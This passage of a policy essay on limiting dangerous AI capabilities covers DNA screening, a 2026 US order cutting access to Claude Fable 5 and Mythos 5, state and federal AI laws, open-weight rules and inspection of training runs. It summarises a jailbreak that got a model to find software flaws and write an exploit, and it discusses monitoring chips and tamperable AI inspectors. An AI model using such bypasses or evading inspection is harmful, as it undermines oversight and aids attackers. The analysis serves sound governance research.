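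DNA companies already apply a similar check to a physical input. They can compare an ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and ask who the customer is. This works whichever AI model the customer used, if any. But an attacker may find a seller that does not screen, or split an order among several that do not share records, so the least careful sellers limit how well the system works. Badly designed rules may also backfire. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that export rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

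### Why policing a capability grows more invasive

Toner wrote her criticism of nonproliferation partly in reply to this plan. She could accept each pillar as part of a broader strategy, but she thinks using them to keep a fixed capability from terrorists indefinitely would require increasing surveillance as the capability became cheaper to develop. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips and three months. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the same job takes about 17,000 chips after one year, 460 after three and 13 after five, even if the chips don't improve. Inspectors can find 100,000 chips by their power use, but to find 13 they would have to search ordinary offices and homes.

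Whether a control is worth having therefore depends partly on its purpose. Toner is pessimistic about location-reporting chips as a defence against terrorists, but thinks similar features might one day help the United States and China check that they are both keeping an agreement about their most advanced models. She has also found that many people who call for nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two, which is much closer to her own view.

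Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a related objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who have done nothing wrong, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider export controls on chips modest and voluntary testing before release mild. But they argue that to keep capabilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. They ask supporters of such powers to say where the restrictions would stop, since each new capability will create pressure for more.

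Their alternative is resilience, which spreads defences across society instead of relying on one barrier that a single technical advance could break. They admit that this requires competent government, which the United States has often lacked, and that limiting access might help in the short run. Better screening of DNA orders, one of the measures they support, also burdens sellers who have harmed nobody. Screening differs from a limit on AI models mainly in scale, because it affects a few specialised customers, while a limit on a general-purpose model affects all its users.

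Governments may also use powers over AI companies for reasons other than safety. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

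### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted defenders in Project Glasswing could use it.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

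The letter did not explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws in it. It objected that applying the government's standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

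Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. This ended a standoff that had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners.

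Because of the order, Anthropic built a new filter, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about blocked biology questions and coding tasks. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of "jailbreaks" (ways round a model's safeguards). The rating would depend on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find.

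The order probably did little to keep hacking skills from criminals. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon test, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An order to Anthropic could not affect that model. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, but outsiders can repeat the test, and American government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong. Meanwhile, defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Bove concluded that the return of both models had restored the situation before the order.

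The case is still good evidence that a government can cut off access to a closed model within hours if the developer is in its jurisdiction. This doesn't require a new law, although it is debatable whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as exporting it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would make anonymous use harder for everyone.

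The order had a more severe consequence than crossing OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which led only to more safeguards. But unlike OpenAI's threshold, the limit was not published in advance, and nobody had named a test that Anthropic could have passed. The order was also extraordinary in all three of the ways Kapoor and Narayanan describe, since it came before any known harm, applied to a developer instead of an attacker, and was issued by officials without a vote in Congress.

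### Which laws can stop a model

The American state laws on frontier AI mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), a first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

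Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can discover that a company is ignoring its own framework, and the company may then change because of embarrassment or a lawsuit. But a company could pass the audit by publishing a weak framework and following it.

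Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The commitments are voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". In December the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is not a law, but a company that missed these dates would break a public promise to the president, which may matter a good deal in practice.

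The government has been stopping some models through less public arrangements. In June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In August it agreed on a voluntary testing framework with the leading companies but kept the rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that month that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". By October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Secret criteria might make it harder for a developer to design a model that only just passes, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether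 officials treat all companies alike.

Three proposals in Congress would put a power to block models into law. As Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Their other terms differ:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
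- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

At recent speeds, 18 months is long enough for open-weight models to match today's closed frontier two or three times over.

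Amodei has asked for powers of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators stationed inside companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and slow the development of frontier AI. The government could also block risky training.

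David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself, for example through rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The charge is most plausible for mandatory testing, which could burden companies that give away models competing with Anthropic's. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, but someone would still have to decide which models qualify. The charge is less plausible for speed limits, since slowing the leaders gives everyone else time to catch up.

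| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No, it mainly requires disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | No, it mainly requires disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | No, but auditors check the company |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No |
| Export-control orders | Used in June 2026, then withdrawn | Yes, if the developer is within American reach |
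| Unpublished federal framework | In use, formally voluntary | Yes, in practice |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed | Yes |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposed | Yes |

### Open weights

Most of these measures depend on the developer still controlling its model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once the weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. An order like the one in June would have almost no effect on a published model, because there would be no service to turn off. Controls on the chips used to train the next model could still have an effect.

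American export law has treated publication as a way out. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of some closed models' weights, but it excluded weights that a developer had published, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. A company would have needed a licence to send certain weights to one foreign customer but not to put them on the internet for everyone. (The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.)

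The government could instead require models to be tested before publication, as Anthropic proposes. In a July statement, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei answered that this would protect his company from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to pass the same safety tests before release, so that testers rather than lawmakers determine whether open models are riskier.

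The same tests could lead to different results for closed and open-weight models. Suppose one of each can help make a pathogen. The closed model might pass because its developer blocks such requests, while the open one would fail if users could easily remove its refusals. Anthropic would then benefit from the rule even if the rule were fair. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* likewise opposes a ban but argues against exempting open models from duties to reduce risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that there are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. For example, a developer might publish a model trained without dangerous biological knowledge and offer the full version only as a hosted service.

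In the United States, a rule against publishing weights might also conflict with the right to free speech. Courts there are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises lawmakers to build protections for speech into any licensing system.

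The greater difficulty is that the best open-weight models come from China. The United States can put a Chinese company on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it, but listing a company does not delete model files that people have already downloaded. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that by July the Chinese government was apparently considering limits of its own.

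On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website or an app. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, so the draft would not restrict models that anyone can already download, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, but officials might still get a chance to examine a new model before its release. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims, but it also said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, so it is unclear how many releases officials would stop.

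### Agreements between states

A rule on publishing weights works much better if every country with capable developers adopts it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. The ban would not require anyone to stop building AI, and it would avoid the harder subject of hacking.

Other proposals go further. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a stated level. The group's *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out a way to do this internationally, though the group now thinks domestic regulation might have to come first. Team Human, a public campaign described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI development. Governments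 have so far agreed on much less. In September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed.

To check a limit on training, inspectors have to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for. Counting new chips is the easiest part because so few companies make the most advanced ones. Large data centres are hard to hide because they are visible from space and use a lot of electricity. It is harder to find out how the chips are being used, since the same chips can train a model or answer users' questions. Training usually needs many chips that constantly exchange data, so limiting how many can connect would make large training runs harder. But during reinforcement learning, the model is producing answers much of the time, which looks more like ordinary use.

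Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by examining a random sample of chips. Suppose each chip kept a record of its work that its owner could not alter, and a state secretly used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run. If inspectors examined 300 chips at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one from that run (1 − 0.99^300). If better algorithms let the state do the same run with 0.1% of its chips, inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. Random checks would also miss any chips that the state had not declared, so a reliable count of the state's chips matters as much as the inspections.

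Companies and governments would not want foreign inspectors to read their code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the site was keeping to the agreement. They describe this as speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, and a state that could tamper with it could falsify its reports.

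### If a major state stays out

A small country outside an agreement may matter little as long as it cannot get enough chips, but the United States or China could train a frontier model without anyone's permission. If China stayed out of an agreement on open weights and its companies kept publishing model weights, malicious actors everywhere would get new capabilities about as soon as they do now. Mandatory testing in the United States would not change that, and Anthropic accepts that testing has to be global and include China to be effective.

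If a state stayed out of an agreement, others could refuse to sell it chips, which would slow its next models, or offer it chips in return for joining. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that might give one state dominance, first by secretly interfering with its training and, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections.

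Sabotage is a poor way to prevent misuse, however. A model can help a terrorist even if it is far too weak to make one country dominant, and few governments would risk a war to stop a company from publishing such a model. Once the model was published, destroying the company's data centre would not remove the copies other people had downloaded.

A government that refuses to sign any treaty may still, to protect itself, ban its companies from publishing dangerous model weights. If it keeps building powerful models in secret, other states have reason to fear them, but terrorists and criminals gain nothing unless someone steals or leaks one.
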